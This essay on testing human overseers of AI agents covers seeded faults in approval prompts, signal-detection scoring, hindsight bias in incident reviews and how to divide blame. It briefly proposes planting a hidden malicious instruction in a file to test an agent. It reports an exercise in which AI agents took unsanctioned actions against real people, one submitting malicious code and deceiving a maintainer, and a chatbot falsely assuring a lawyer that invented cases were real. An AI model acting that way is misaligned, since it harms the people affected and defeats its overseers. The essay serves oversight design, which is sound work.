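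Deployers need equivalents of both tests. A seeded fault at the approval prompt tests only the overseer, just as a projected bomb tests only how well a screener reads X-rays. For a covert test, someone could hide a malicious instruction in a file on a copy of the gym company's system and let the agent find it. The company would learn whether the automated check, the engineer and the safeguards stopped the attack, and whether the agent obeyed a refusal. An outsider should run this test, because TSA officials thought that local staff had struggled to keep their own tests secret, and the contractor's first results seemed to confirm it.

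### A protocol for the approval prompt

The gym company can copy most of the airport method.

1. Take the faults from the written standard. The engineer has to notice or question five of the dangerous states on the company's list, so the company writes about 20 imitations of each, varying the table, the wording and the apparent purpose. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends a large library that is representative of the threats people must detect. The company leaves out the three states that nobody could fairly expect the engineer to notice, and tests its safeguards against those instead.

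2. Make the faults harmless. The imitation exists only on the engineer's screen, and the test software discards the answer before it reaches the agent. It then reveals the test and shows the agent's real request. Before using an imitation, someone should approve it on a disconnected copy of the system to make sure that nothing runs. Whoever handles security incidents also needs to know about the tests, or a conscientious engineer's report could shut down the live service.

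3. Mix them into ordinary work at a low rate. Airports typically add threats to between 1% and 4% of bags. At 3%, an engineer who answers 12 prompts a day would see a seeded fault about once every three working days. The times should be random and cover the whole day. CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research centre, describes a study in which busy screeners began to miss more imitations after ten minutes, and then got worse at an increasing rate.

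4. Record what the engineer does with safe actions. Buser and colleagues couldn't calculate a false-alarm rate because the airport's software kept only a total of rejected bags, many of which really did break a rule, such as the limit on liquids. Engineers also refuse commands for reasons other than danger, so the prompt should ask for a short reason.

5. Repeat the test on a schedule, and whenever the screen, the agent's model or the engineer's duties change.

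The fourth step works better with matched pairs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a proposal for measuring oversight of AI in software security, includes flaw-free controls alongside the flawed items. For every imitation deletion of a live table, the gym company could show a similar deletion of a test table. An engineer who refuses both is probably reacting to the word "delete" without checking which table it applies to.

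The company should count catches by the same rules as its written standard, so a test that puts a fake password in a file has to include the scanner's flag.

### Measuring judgement separately from suspicion

Suppose the company showed the engineer 40 seeded faults, and the engineer refused 30 of them. An independent reviewer also picked 400 safe prompts at random from the engineer's ordinary ones, and the engineer refused 20 of those. The catch rate is 75% and the false-alarm rate is 5%.

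The company can put these two rates into the signal detection formulas for sensitivity and threshold. Researchers usually write sensitivity as d′ ("d-prime") and call the threshold the criterion, or c:

- d′ = z(0.75) − z(0.05) = 0.67 + 1.64 ≈ 2.3
- c = −½ × [z(0.75) + z(0.05)] = −½ × (0.67 − 1.64) ≈ 0.5

A d′ of zero means the person can't tell dangerous actions from safe ones, and a higher d′ means they distinguish the two more reliably. If c is zero, the share of dangerous actions they approve equals the share of safe actions they refuse. A positive c means they need stronger evidence of danger before they refuse, and a negative c means they refuse on weaker evidence.

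| | Dangerous actions refused | Safe actions refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer | 30 of 40 | 20 of 400 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| Someone who refuses almost everything | 39 of 40 | 390 of 400 | 0 | −2.0 |
| Someone who approves almost everything | 4 of 40 | 4 of 400 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| The company's standard | 80% | 1% | 3.2 | 0.7 |

The standard in the last row combines the 80% catch rate for deleting a live table with the 1% limit on needless refusals. The engineer can't meet it by becoming more or less suspicious. Refusing only 1% of safe actions would lower the catch rate to about 50%, while catching 80% of the faults would raise needless refusals to about 7%. The company has to make dangerous actions easier to recognise, through training or a better screen, or relax the standard.

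These calculations assume that people's suspicion of safe actions and of dangerous ones follows two bell curves of equal width. This is a convenient approximation, and 40 faults are too few to check it. The formula also fails when someone catches every fault, because z of 100% is infinite. A common fix is to add 0.5 to the number of catches and 1 to the number of faults, and to adjust the false alarms in the same way.

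An overseer can have a good d′ and still be wrong in nearly all of their refusals. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the agent's real actions is dangerous. Out of 100,000 actions, the engineer would correctly refuse 75 of the 100 dangerous ones and needlessly refuse 4,995 of the 99,900 safe ones. Only about 1.5% of the refusals would be correct, compared with 60% (30 of 50) in the test. A manager who looked only at real refusals might decide that the engineer had poor judgement, but the figure is low mainly because dangerous actions are rare.

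### How many seeded faults are enough

An engineer who catches 17 of 20 seeded faults has scored 85%, which appears to meet an 80% standard. But 20 faults say little about the engineer's true catch rate. The Wilson interval, a standard way of calculating the range of true rates that fit a result, gives these figures at 95% confidence:

| Result | True catch rates compatible with it |
|---|---|
| 17 of 20 | 64% to 95% |
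| 34 of 40 | 71% to 93% |
| 85 of 100 | 77% to 91% |
| 340 of 400 | 81% to 88% |

All four engineers scored 85%, but only the last has shown a true rate above 80%. The engineer who caught 30 of 40 scored below the standard for catches, but that result fits a true rate of anywhere from 60% to 86%, so the company can't conclude that the engineer's true rate is below the standard. It can conclude that the false-alarm rate is too high, because 20 refusals in 400 safe actions imply a true rate of at least 3%.

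Testing a stricter standard takes many faults. Suppose the company wants to show with 95% confidence that an overseer misses fewer than 5% of dangerous actions. Someone who misses exactly 5% has a probability of 0.95ⁿ of catching n faults in a row, which first drops below 5% when n is 59. The overseer therefore has to catch 59 faults without a miss. If the company allows one miss, the test needs 93 faults. Even an overseer who misses only 1% of dangerous actions has a 45% chance of missing at least one of the 59.

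Comparing people with each other also requires a lot of data. Buser and colleagues measure reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. A reliability of 0.7, enough for a rough first indication, required about 100 imitation threats per screener. If a result has consequences for the person, they recommend at least 0.8, which required 214 on average. A reliability of 0.9 required 481. The number of threats needed grew over the four years because screeners' scores bunched together near the top.

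Airport screeners saw an average of 345 imitations every six months. The gym company's engineer, with 12 prompts a day and a seeding rate of 3%, would see about 80 seeded faults a year. A small deployer therefore can't rank its engineers on seeded faults alone. If it has several engineers, it can pool their results to estimate the group's catch rate.

The company could also show each person 60 faults in a separate afternoon session, but people may do better when they know they are being tested and faults are common, as the radiologists did. Such sessions are useful for comparing people or screens under the same conditions. Only planting faults during ordinary work gives a detection rate the company could use to plan its safeguards, and even that rate may be too high.

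### A weak overseer or a bad screen

If an engineer catches 9 of 20 faults, the engineer may be weak or the screen may hide the danger. Testing the same engineer again on the same screen won't settle it. The company needs several people to use more than one screen. Here are invented results for four engineers:

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer A | 9 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Engineer B | 10 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
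| Engineer C | 8 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Engineer D | 3 of 20 | 7 of 20 |

Engineers A, B and C all did badly with the old prompt and well with the new one, so the old prompt was the problem. Blaming any of them for their first score would have been a mistake. Engineer D did worse than the others with both prompts and needs training or a different job. If the company had tested only Engineer D, it might have rejected the new prompt even though it was well designed.

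The company should divide the faults into two matched sets and show each set to half the engineers on the old prompt and to the other half on the new one. Otherwise, engineers may do better with one prompt only because its faults were easier, which was a weakness of Microsoft's comparison of three summaries. Half the engineers should also start with the new prompt, because people improve with practice. The seminar report *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer and colleagues, lists comparisons between interfaces as a way to evaluate oversight.

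The results for each fault are also useful. If all four engineers catch the deletions but none of them questions the administrator role on either screen, neither the engineers nor the new layout explains the misses. The company may have misclassified that danger in its standard.

The comparison should also include false-alarm rates. A new prompt with a large red border might raise everyone's catch rate by making them refuse more of everything, including actions they should approve. In that case, c would fall while d′ stayed about the same.

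### How overseers can pass without noticing more

The simplest way to pass is to refuse everything. If the company rewards only catches, the engineer in the second row of the earlier table, who refuses 98% of safe actions, gets the best score. Mitchell and colleagues warn that measures of oversight are subject to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once people target it. A limit on false alarms helps, though overseers could still learn to refuse only the kinds of action the company tends to imitate.

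Overseers can also learn to recognise the fakes. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, asked 83 screeners to examine 600 bag images with and without projected threats. In about one image in six, the threat looked out of place. In one tray, for example, a laptop, watch and belt lay in line while the bomb lay at an odd angle. Poorly aligned threats were easier to find, but the effect on the whole test was small. The researchers estimate that without this flaw, the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%.

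Imitation commands may have a similar flaw. A request to delete the bookings table will look odd if the agent has spent the morning changing button colours. The test software should choose imitations that fit the current task and copy the agent's usual wording. The European airport replaced at least a tenth of its images every year, and Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easiest ones faster when the average score approaches 90%. New imitations also show whether people have memorised the old ones. If the engineer catches 90% of last year's faults and 60% of this year's, the lower figure is the better guide.

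Even convincing fakes may be easier to catch than the agent's own mistakes. Ghanem proposes checking this by dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the agent's mistakes by their miss rate on faults from elsewhere. Suppose the engineer misses 25% of seeded faults, but a later audit finds that they approved 40% of the agent's real mistakes. The ratio is 1.6, so the seeded test overstates how well the engineer catches the agent's mistakes. One possible cause is that the engineer reads the agent's explanation before forming an opinion, which makes their judgment less independent. Ghanem presents this as a hypothesis for others to test. The gym company would also need to wait for enough real mistakes to calculate the ratio, which is a good reason to record every error its safeguards catch.

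Seeding faults changes the job being tested, because people find targets more easily when they are more common. If one real action in 1,000 is dangerous, adding faults to 3% of prompts makes apparent danger about 30 times as common. This helps overseers as long as the seeding continues, but a company that stops after a good result can't assume that the catch rate will stay the same. The benefit may also be limited to the kinds of danger the company imitates.

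Overseers can also get used to danger being fake. Buser and colleagues note that screeners who see only fake threats projected by the software may assume that a bag is safe once they are told it contains no projection. If the engineer refuses a deletion that was not a test, the next screen should make clear that the request was real and give the name of the person to call.

Missing results can also mislead a deployer. Grover reports that nearly 14% of American airports submitted no threat projection results for the 2013 financial year. The TSA attributed this to software problems that led staff to switch projection off on new X-ray machines, and to older machines that couldn't upload their results. A gym company engineer with no misses this month may have been shown no seeded faults, so the report should always include how many the engineer was shown.

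### Fairness to the people being tested

An overseer can't consent to each seeded fault without learning that it is fake. But the company can explain the programme beforehand, including how often tests occur and what happens after a miss. The screeners at the European airport knew that their employer was monitoring them in this way, and their results still predicted how they did in covert tests. In some countries, the company may also have to consult staff representatives before the programme starts.

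Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such tests are workplace surveillance, and that employers can reuse the data for purposes such as performance reviews. They suggest that a missed fault should lead to a break, a change of duties or more training. A company that promises this should also decide who can see individual results and when it will delete them. If engineers think a missed fault could affect their pay, they have a strong reason to refuse everything or warn each other about the tests.

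Chance can make a reasonable pass mark unfair. Suppose the company requires 16 catches out of 20 because its standard is 80%. An engineer whose true catch rate is exactly 80% would fail 37% of the time. It would be fairer to retrain anyone who catches 12 or fewer and show another set of faults to anyone who catches 13 to 15. Only about 3% of engineers with a true rate of 80% would then go straight to retraining, compared with 58% of those with a true rate of 60%. Most of the others with a true rate of 60% would be shown the second set.

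The TSA has a stricter rule: a screener who fails an operational test must immediately stop doing that task and complete training before returning to it. That may suit an airport, where other screeners can take over, but it suits the gym company less well because removing its only overseer would leave nobody to answer the prompts. Before it starts testing, the company needs to arrange cover or decide that the agent will stop work while the engineer retrains.

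Tests should also assess the workload that managers set. If an engineer misses faults because the company sends them 200 prompts a day, more training will achieve little. Showing a sample of the same faults to engineers with a lighter workload would show how much of the problem is due to the workload the company set.

### Skills that fade with long supervision

An overseer who passes this year may fail in three years. Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's irony of automation to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They add that people who use an agent from the start may never acquire the skills to judge its work. The gym company's engineer might approve database commands for two years without writing one, and slowly lose the ability to tell what an unusual command would do.

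The argument is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Much of the evidence Mitchell and colleagues cite concerns other uses of automation. For example, one study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. None of the cited work follows the same people through years of supervising agents. Some overseers may instead improve as they learn how their agent tends to fail.

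The company can check by testing two abilities separately. Seeded faults show how well the engineer reviews the agent's actions. A task without the agent, such as restoring a table from a backup by hand, shows whether the engineer can still do the underlying work. If the engineer catches fewer faults but still does the task well, the more likely causes are boredom, too many prompts or a change in the screen. If both get worse, the engineer has probably lost skill and needs practice. Ghanem recommends regular unaided practice for reviewers, and Mitchell and colleagues also suggest rotating people between doing a task with AI and without it.

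Seeded faults reveal a decline only slowly. The company would need about 80 seeded faults in each of two periods to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the true catch rate from 80% to 60%. For an engineer who answers 12 prompts a day, that means comparing one year with the next. Having the engineer do a task without the agent every three months could give an earlier warning, but the engineer would spend a few hours on work the agent could have done faster.

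## Judging after an incident whether the overseer should have noticed

An engineer who did well on every test with seeded faults may still approve a command that destroys a live database. The employer then has to decide whether the engineer should have noticed, as does a court if somebody sues. Both already know which command did the damage, and experiments suggest that this knowledge makes people judge too harshly, even when they try to put it aside.

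### What hindsight does to a judgment

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, had 76 Stanford students listen to a recording about a city drawbridge. In one version, a city committee was deciding whether to hire a bridge operator for the winter, in case ice and debris dammed the river. In the others, the city had decided against hiring one, the river had flooded a bakery, and the bakery was suing. The witnesses gave nearly the same evidence in every version. An operator cost $100,000 a year and a flood would cost $1 million, so under the Hand formula the city needed an operator only if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%.

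Of the 25 students who didn't know about the flood, six (24%) would have hired the operator. Of the 51 who did know, 29 (57%) held the city liable for not hiring one. About half of those 51 had heard the judge warn them about hindsight and ask them to imagine how events could have turned out differently. The warning made almost no difference. Of those who heard it, 56% found the city liable, compared with 58% of those who didn't.

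The students decided alone, without a jury's discussion or an instruction on the burden of proof. A trial may also invite blame, unlike a planning meeting. The evidence on warnings is mixed too. A 2004 review by Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues found no significant benefit from attempts to reduce hindsight bias, while Conklin's *I Knew It All Along* (2022) calls one jury instruction promising. According to Kamin and Rachlinski, the successful attempts made people state reasons why things might have gone otherwise. An investigator could do the same by writing down how the approved command might have been harmless.

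Some of the effect may be sound reasoning. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, treats an outcome as possible evidence of how good a decision was. If the yearly chance of a flood is equally likely to be 5% or 15%, the best estimate is 10%, and a flood in the first year should raise it to 12.5%. An agent's deletion of a database is likewise some evidence that the agent was riskier than people thought, but not that the overseer could see the danger on the screen.

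Experiments on vision are more relevant to that question. In 2004, Erin Harley, Keri Carlsen and Geoffrey Loftus showed people blurred photographs of celebrities that gradually became clear, and noted when each person recognised the face. People who already knew whose face it was then estimated how blurred it could be for somebody else to recognise it. In all three experiments they overestimated what a newcomer would recognise, and asking them to avoid the mistake didn't reduce it. Bernstein, Erdfelder and colleagues (2011), in *Hindsight Bias From 3 to 95 Years of Age*, tested 194 people on visual and verbal tasks and found hindsight bias in every age group.

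People also overestimate how much they notice. Simons and Ambinder (2005) describe experiments in which a stranger changed into someone else during a conversation, or two people in a photograph exchanged heads. Half the observers missed the change. In 2000, Daniel Levin and colleagues described changes like these to people, and most were confident that they would notice. A manager who says "I would have seen that" about an approval prompt is making the same kind of prediction and, unlike the overseer, already knows which line of the log to read. Nobody has measured how large the error is for approval prompts.

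### Replaying the incident

An employer can better judge whether the overseer should have noticed by having other people do the overseer's job without knowing how the incident ended. The procedure has four steps.

1. Rebuild what was on the overseer's screen, using the version of the software they had, and establish how long each cue was visible. A tidy extract from the log is a poor substitute because someone has already picked out the important lines.
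2. Recover the preceding prompts and the workload: how many the overseer had answered that day, how fast new ones were arriving, and what else they were supposed to be doing.
3. Show the same sequence to comparable overseers who don't know the outcome. They should match the comparison person in the deployer's written standard.
4. Use the results to answer the four questions about cue, perception, knowledge and power to act.

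The reviewers must answer the prompts themselves, because asking whether they would have noticed the problem only produces more overconfident predictions. They should also work through several ordinary sequences in which nothing goes wrong, or they will guess that every sequence contains a disaster. Whoever runs the session shouldn't know which prompt matters either, since a pause or a glance could give it away. Reviewers should give a reason for each refusal, so that the employer can tell whether they noticed the problem or refused by luck.

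The replay will never be exact. Reviewers know somebody is studying them, which may make them more careful, but their own database isn't at risk. They also won't have spent months watching the agent get things right.

### Nine catches out of 30

Suppose the gym company's agent was cleaning up after a data import, at a time when the engineer still answered about 200 prompts a day. At 4:40 one afternoon, the engineer approved a command that deleted five tables. Four were temporary, with names such as `tmp_import_41`, but the third in the list was `bookings`, the live table. The prompt was open for three seconds. It was the engineer's 140th that day, and the previous 11 were for commands that deleted only temporary tables.

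The company replays the last hour to 30 engineers from other firms and shows the final prompt by itself to 30 more:

| What the reviewers answered | How many refused |
|---|---|
| The fatal prompt, at the end of the hour | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| The 11 harmless deletions before it | 10 of 330 (3%) |
| The fatal prompt by itself | 27 of 30 (90%) |

Nine of the 30 reviewers refused, well above the 3% that general suspicion would produce, so most of those nine probably saw the problem. Before revealing the outcome, the company asks the other 21 which tables the command deleted. Eighteen hadn't seen `bookings` in the list, and three had seen it but assumed it was a test copy.

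The cue was therefore on the screen, and the engineer could have refused. Only three reviewers misunderstood what they read, so lack of knowledge was a minor problem. The main problem was failing to notice the table's name, which people saw when they had a single prompt to read but usually missed after an hour of similar ones.

The result rules out the accusation that any competent engineer would have caught this. With 30 reviewers, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 48%, far below the 80% in the company's written standard. That standard was unrealistic for this screen and workload, and the company should have found this out by testing.

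We also learn very little about this particular engineer from the miss. Suppose one engineer in ten approves deletions without reading them, and the rest, like the reviewers, miss the command 70% of the time. After a miss, the chance that this engineer is a non-reader rises only from 10% to 14%. If 90% of the reviewers had caught the command at the end of the hour, the chance would have risen to 53%.

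But a 30% catch rate doesn't prove that the engineer took reasonable care. A court can decide that nearly everyone is careless, as the tugboat owner in *The T.J. Hooper* learned. The fact that 27 people refused when shown only the prompt shows that the danger could be recognized from it. The replay also leaves out what only this engineer knew, such as whether the agent had tried to delete a live table the week before.

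Whether the engineer could have slowed down also matters. If the company had told its engineers to let the queue wait when they were busy, spending three seconds on a five-table deletion looks careless, and I would give the engineer a warning at most. If the company had complained whenever the agent was idle, most of the fault is the company's, and I would not discipline the engineer.

Hiring 30 engineers for an hour each at $90 an hour costs $2,700, which is cheap if someone could lose their job. If the incident caused only a small loss, the employer could ask five people instead. If none of the five catches the danger, the true share of people who would catch it could still be as high as about 45%, but the result should be enough to stop a manager from calling the mistake obvious.

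### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to supervise the car. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed what happened almost second by second. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this timeline:

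| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | Vasquez looked down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | The car detected Herzberg but classified her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 | The car came out of a curve onto the straight |
| 1.2 | The software recognised an emergency and, by design, held back its response for a second |
| About 1 | Vasquez looked up |
| 0.2 | The car sounded an alert |
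| 0.02 | Vasquez began to steer |

Herzberg was visible throughout. Four nights later, a police officer drove the same car slowly towards a colleague dressed like Herzberg and could see her from 637 feet away. The officer knew to look for a pedestrian, so the test is better evidence that Herzberg could be seen than that an unwarned driver would have noticed her. Investigators who relied on the car's own video would have underestimated how visible she was. She appears in it only about two seconds before the impact, but people who visited the road at night found it much brighter than the recording suggests. An investigator who replays an agent incident from poor screen captures could similarly underestimate what the overseer was able to see.

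The NTSB also recognized that even an attentive driver might have missed Herzberg while the car was in the curve, because drivers tend not to look beyond their own lane there. Such a driver would have had two to four seconds to notice and respond. An ordinary reaction takes up a good part of that time, but the investigators thought it was probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

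Vasquez had the knowledge and the power to act. Uber's three-week training covered pedestrians who step into the road, and Vasquez had completed this route in self-driving mode 73 times. So the dispute is about why Vasquez was looking down. During the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads, Vasquez looked towards the bottom of the console 34% of the time, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. A personal phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. According to Fox News (2023), Vasquez's lawyers said the show was only playing in the background and that their client was looking at the messaging app Uber's employees used for work.

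If that was true, Uber bears more of the blame, because it had given a lone supervisor something else to read. No trial tested the claim. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and Newsday (2023) reports that Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and was sentenced to three years' supervised probation. Uber settled with Herzberg's family, and in 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging the company.

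Htin calls Vasquez a "liability sponge" and attributes the streaming to the vigilance decrement, with a bored brain looking for stimulation. The record supports this only in part. Vasquez put the phone in the console about 15 minutes before the drive began, so boredom with the drive can't explain that decision. But Uber had caught 18 of its operators using phones in the 11 months to February 2018, even though it rarely checked the cameras pointed at them, so it had good reason to expect more cases.

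Uber had also removed most of the safeguards that might have compensated for an inattentive supervisor. About five months before the crash, it had cut the crew from two people to one. It had also turned off the emergency braking that Volvo built into the car, which avoided the collision in 17 of the 20 variations Volvo simulated. The NTSB named the supervisor's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's weak safety culture as a contributing factor.

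*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from the Arizona State Law Journal, describes the car as Level 3 and asks whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly. That would be a good defence for someone who only had to respond to the car's alerts, since the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. But Uber had told its operators to watch the road with their hands hovering over the wheel, which is closer to the Level 2 standard. A blind replay wouldn't have helped Vasquez much either, because Vasquez wasn't looking at the road and the replay would have measured how often people who are looking see a pedestrian.

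### A jury divides the fault

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the driver's mistake was just as plain, but a jury still held the manufacturer partly responsible. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that he bent down to look for a dropped phone as the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. The car hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing nearby. She died, and he was badly hurt.

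According to Fortune (2025), McGee admitted he was wrong to be distracted, and he settled with the victims separately. Tesla said its technology had nothing to do with the crash. The victims' lawyers argued that the name "Autopilot" itself showed Tesla was willing to mislead drivers. In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible (*Benavides v. Tesla*, CarComplaints).

That percentage determined only a small part of Tesla's bill. Tesla owed about $43 million in compensation, which implies the jury valued the harm at about $129 million. The other $200 million was punitive damages, which punish a company's own conduct. A federal judge upheld the award in February 2026. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked an appeals court to overturn the award or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, as 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决*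 (2026) reports. If the court counts only Tesla's share of the compensation, that limit would reduce the total to about $170 million.

The verdict shows that an inquiry needn't end with "the human should have noticed", even when the human agrees. But a third isn't necessarily the right share for the maker of an agent, because juries have no formula for such a number, and another jury could have chosen 10% or 60% on the same evidence.

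### When checking was cheap

Lawyers who file court papers citing cases that an AI system invented have a much weaker excuse than most overseers. In 2023, Judge Kevin Castel of the federal court in Manhattan fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca* after their brief cited decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and accepted its assurance, much as the auditors in *Thomas Gerrard* accepted the managing director's explanations. Castel did not object to lawyers using AI, but they had to make sure their filings were accurate. Another important reason for the fine was that the lawyers stood by the fake decisions after the other side couldn't find them.

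In a 2025 Californian insurance dispute, careful reading wasn't enough to catch fake citations in a legal brief. Michael Wilner, a former judge whom the court had appointed to handle part of the case, found the brief's authorities persuasive until he looked them up and discovered that some didn't exist. About nine of its 27 citations were wrong in some way. At two minutes each, checking all 27 would have taken less than an hour. Wilner ordered the law firms to pay about $31,000 and did not penalise the individual lawyers.

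These lawyers could have found the cue with an ordinary check. But their cases are a poor guide to most approval prompts. A lawyer has days to check a brief and, by signing it, tells the court that somebody has checked it. An engineer's click on "Allow" has no such agreed meaning unless the employer has written one down.

### Two agent incidents

The loss of Alexey Grigorev's database shows how hard it is to judge a failed human check without records. Even his interview with Rootly leaves it unclear whether he approved the command that deleted the database or only failed to stop it. Nobody has published a recording of his screen, so nobody can say how long the unpacking of the archive was visible. With a recording, other Terraform users could watch the same few minutes while copying files between two computers. If most of them also let the command run, his admission of fault would be better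 evidence that he is conscientious than that he was careless. His earlier decision to turn off the permission checks would still have to be judged separately.

In July 2026, a human maintainer of a public software project refused malicious code that an AI agent had submitted and tried to deceive the maintainer into accepting. The agent was part of a cybersecurity exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, and had access to the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of the exercise's 122 runs. The malicious code submission was the most serious case.

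The maintainer was in a better position than most overseers. The code came from strangers and there was no deadline to accept it, so the maintainer had little to lose by refusing. An engineer who approves their own agent's work wants the task finished and has usually seen the agent do well. AISI doesn't say what gave the code away, and it admits that in several cases success and failure were close, with human vigilance making the difference. We shouldn't conclude from one refusal that every maintainer should catch such code, or from one disaster that every engineer should have prevented it.

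The maintainer also wasn't responsible for supervising these agents. AISI was, and its staff had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it ran. The unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July. The security team noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July, then contained the incident within about an hour. AISI blames its own decisions about internet access and monitoring, and says it was too slow to revisit them as the models improved. Investigators who asked only who had been on duty would have missed this.

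### How fault may divide

A replay can also help to divide fault, because the pattern of catches suggests who could have prevented the miss:

| Result of the replay | Where it points |
|---|---|
| Most reviewers catch the danger in the full sequence | The overseer, unless something made their situation harder |
| Most miss it in the full sequence but catch it in a single prompt | The deployer, which sets the workload |
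| Most miss it even in a single prompt, but catch it once they see the full record | The developer, or whoever designed the screen |
| Most miss it with the full record and plenty of time | Nobody who relied on a person to notice; ask who should have supplied a safeguard |

More than one party can be at fault. In the gym company's case, the developer could have made the prompt highlight any live table, which might take a day's work. The engineers could have achieved the same thing by spending ten more seconds on each of 200 prompts, but that would take 33 minutes every day. Htin cites the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's principle that liability should fall on whoever could have avoided the harm most cheaply. Here that is the developer, though the deployer could also have sent the engineers fewer prompts.

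There is still a case for holding overseers personally responsible. Sometimes the overseer is the last person who can prevent the harm, as Vasquez was. Some failures are choices, such as watching a show while on duty or turning off a protection to save time. Personal responsibility may also make it easier for overseers to refuse an action their employer wants. An engineer can say "I have to sign for this," and a manager will respect that reason.

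The usual objection to blaming overseers is that it hides bad design. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied several well-known accidents involving automated systems and their media coverage. A moral crumple zone is a person with little control who takes the blame for an accident, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Htin gives the example of social workers who use predictive software. If they override it and a child is hurt, people accuse them of ignoring the data, and if they follow it and it discriminates, people accuse them of enforcing its bias.

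Uber's later changes support this reply. The company put a second operator back in each car, monitored the driver's attention in real time and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. None of this required prosecuting Vasquez, and each change would help if another driver got distracted. But the reply doesn't show that Vasquez did nothing wrong, since an overseer can be careless even when the system is badly designed.

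Hindsight also makes deployers look worse. The defendant in Kamin and Rachlinski's experiment was a city that had left out a precaution, much like a deployer that didn't pay for a second reviewer. Moving all the blame from the overseer to the deployer would therefore repeat the error. An inquiry should ask what the deployer knew at the time about its workload, test results and near misses, just as it asks what the overseer could see.

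I would hold overseers responsible for missing problems that most comparable people catch in a replay, for deliberately ignoring warnings, and for choosing to switch off protections. Employers should also separate finding the cause from deciding on discipline, because engineers who expect to lose their jobs over an honest account will give less honest ones. American law does something similar by barring NTSB reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

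### The records that must exist

None of this is possible if the deployer kept only a list of approved commands. A fair judgment needs the following:

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The prompt exactly as it appeared, including what was hidden until the user scrolled or clicked | Whether there was a cue |
| When the prompt appeared, when the overseer answered it and what they opened in between | Whether they could have perceived the cue |
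| Earlier prompts and answers, the number of agents and the hours on duty | How the workload affected perception |
| The overseer's training, seeded-fault results and any earlier incidents they dealt with | What they knew |
| Whether a refusal or stop command took effect, and how quickly | Whether they could have acted |
| Changes to permissions and automatic checks, and who made them | Who removed a protection |
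| Whether a person or an agent submitted the approval | Whether the overseer made the decision at all |

Logs can damage an overseer's defence as well as support it. Vasquez reported using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet had recorded no touches. The phone was out of the camera's view, so investigators knew about the television show only because the police obtained records from the streaming companies. Most employers can't demand such records, so they should be cautious about claims that an engineer was distracted.

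Someone other than the agent and the overseer should control the logs, and neither of those two should be able to edit them. The deployer also has to keep the logs long enough, and the AI Act's six-month minimum, once it applies, may be too short for an error that surfaces in the annual accounts. Exact copies of prompts may contain passwords or customers' details, so the deployer should restrict who can open them. The deployer doesn't need to film engineers' faces, because recording how long they spend on each prompt gives most of the same information and is less intrusive.

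If the deployer failed to keep a record that would have settled the matter, the overseer should get the benefit of the doubt. Otherwise a company could improve its position by recording less. European law already does something similar for developers. As Htin explains, the EU's Product Liability Directive lets a court presume that an AI system caused the harm if the system's complexity makes it excessively difficult for the victim to prove causation. The developer can rebut the presumption with evidence such as logs. The directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026.
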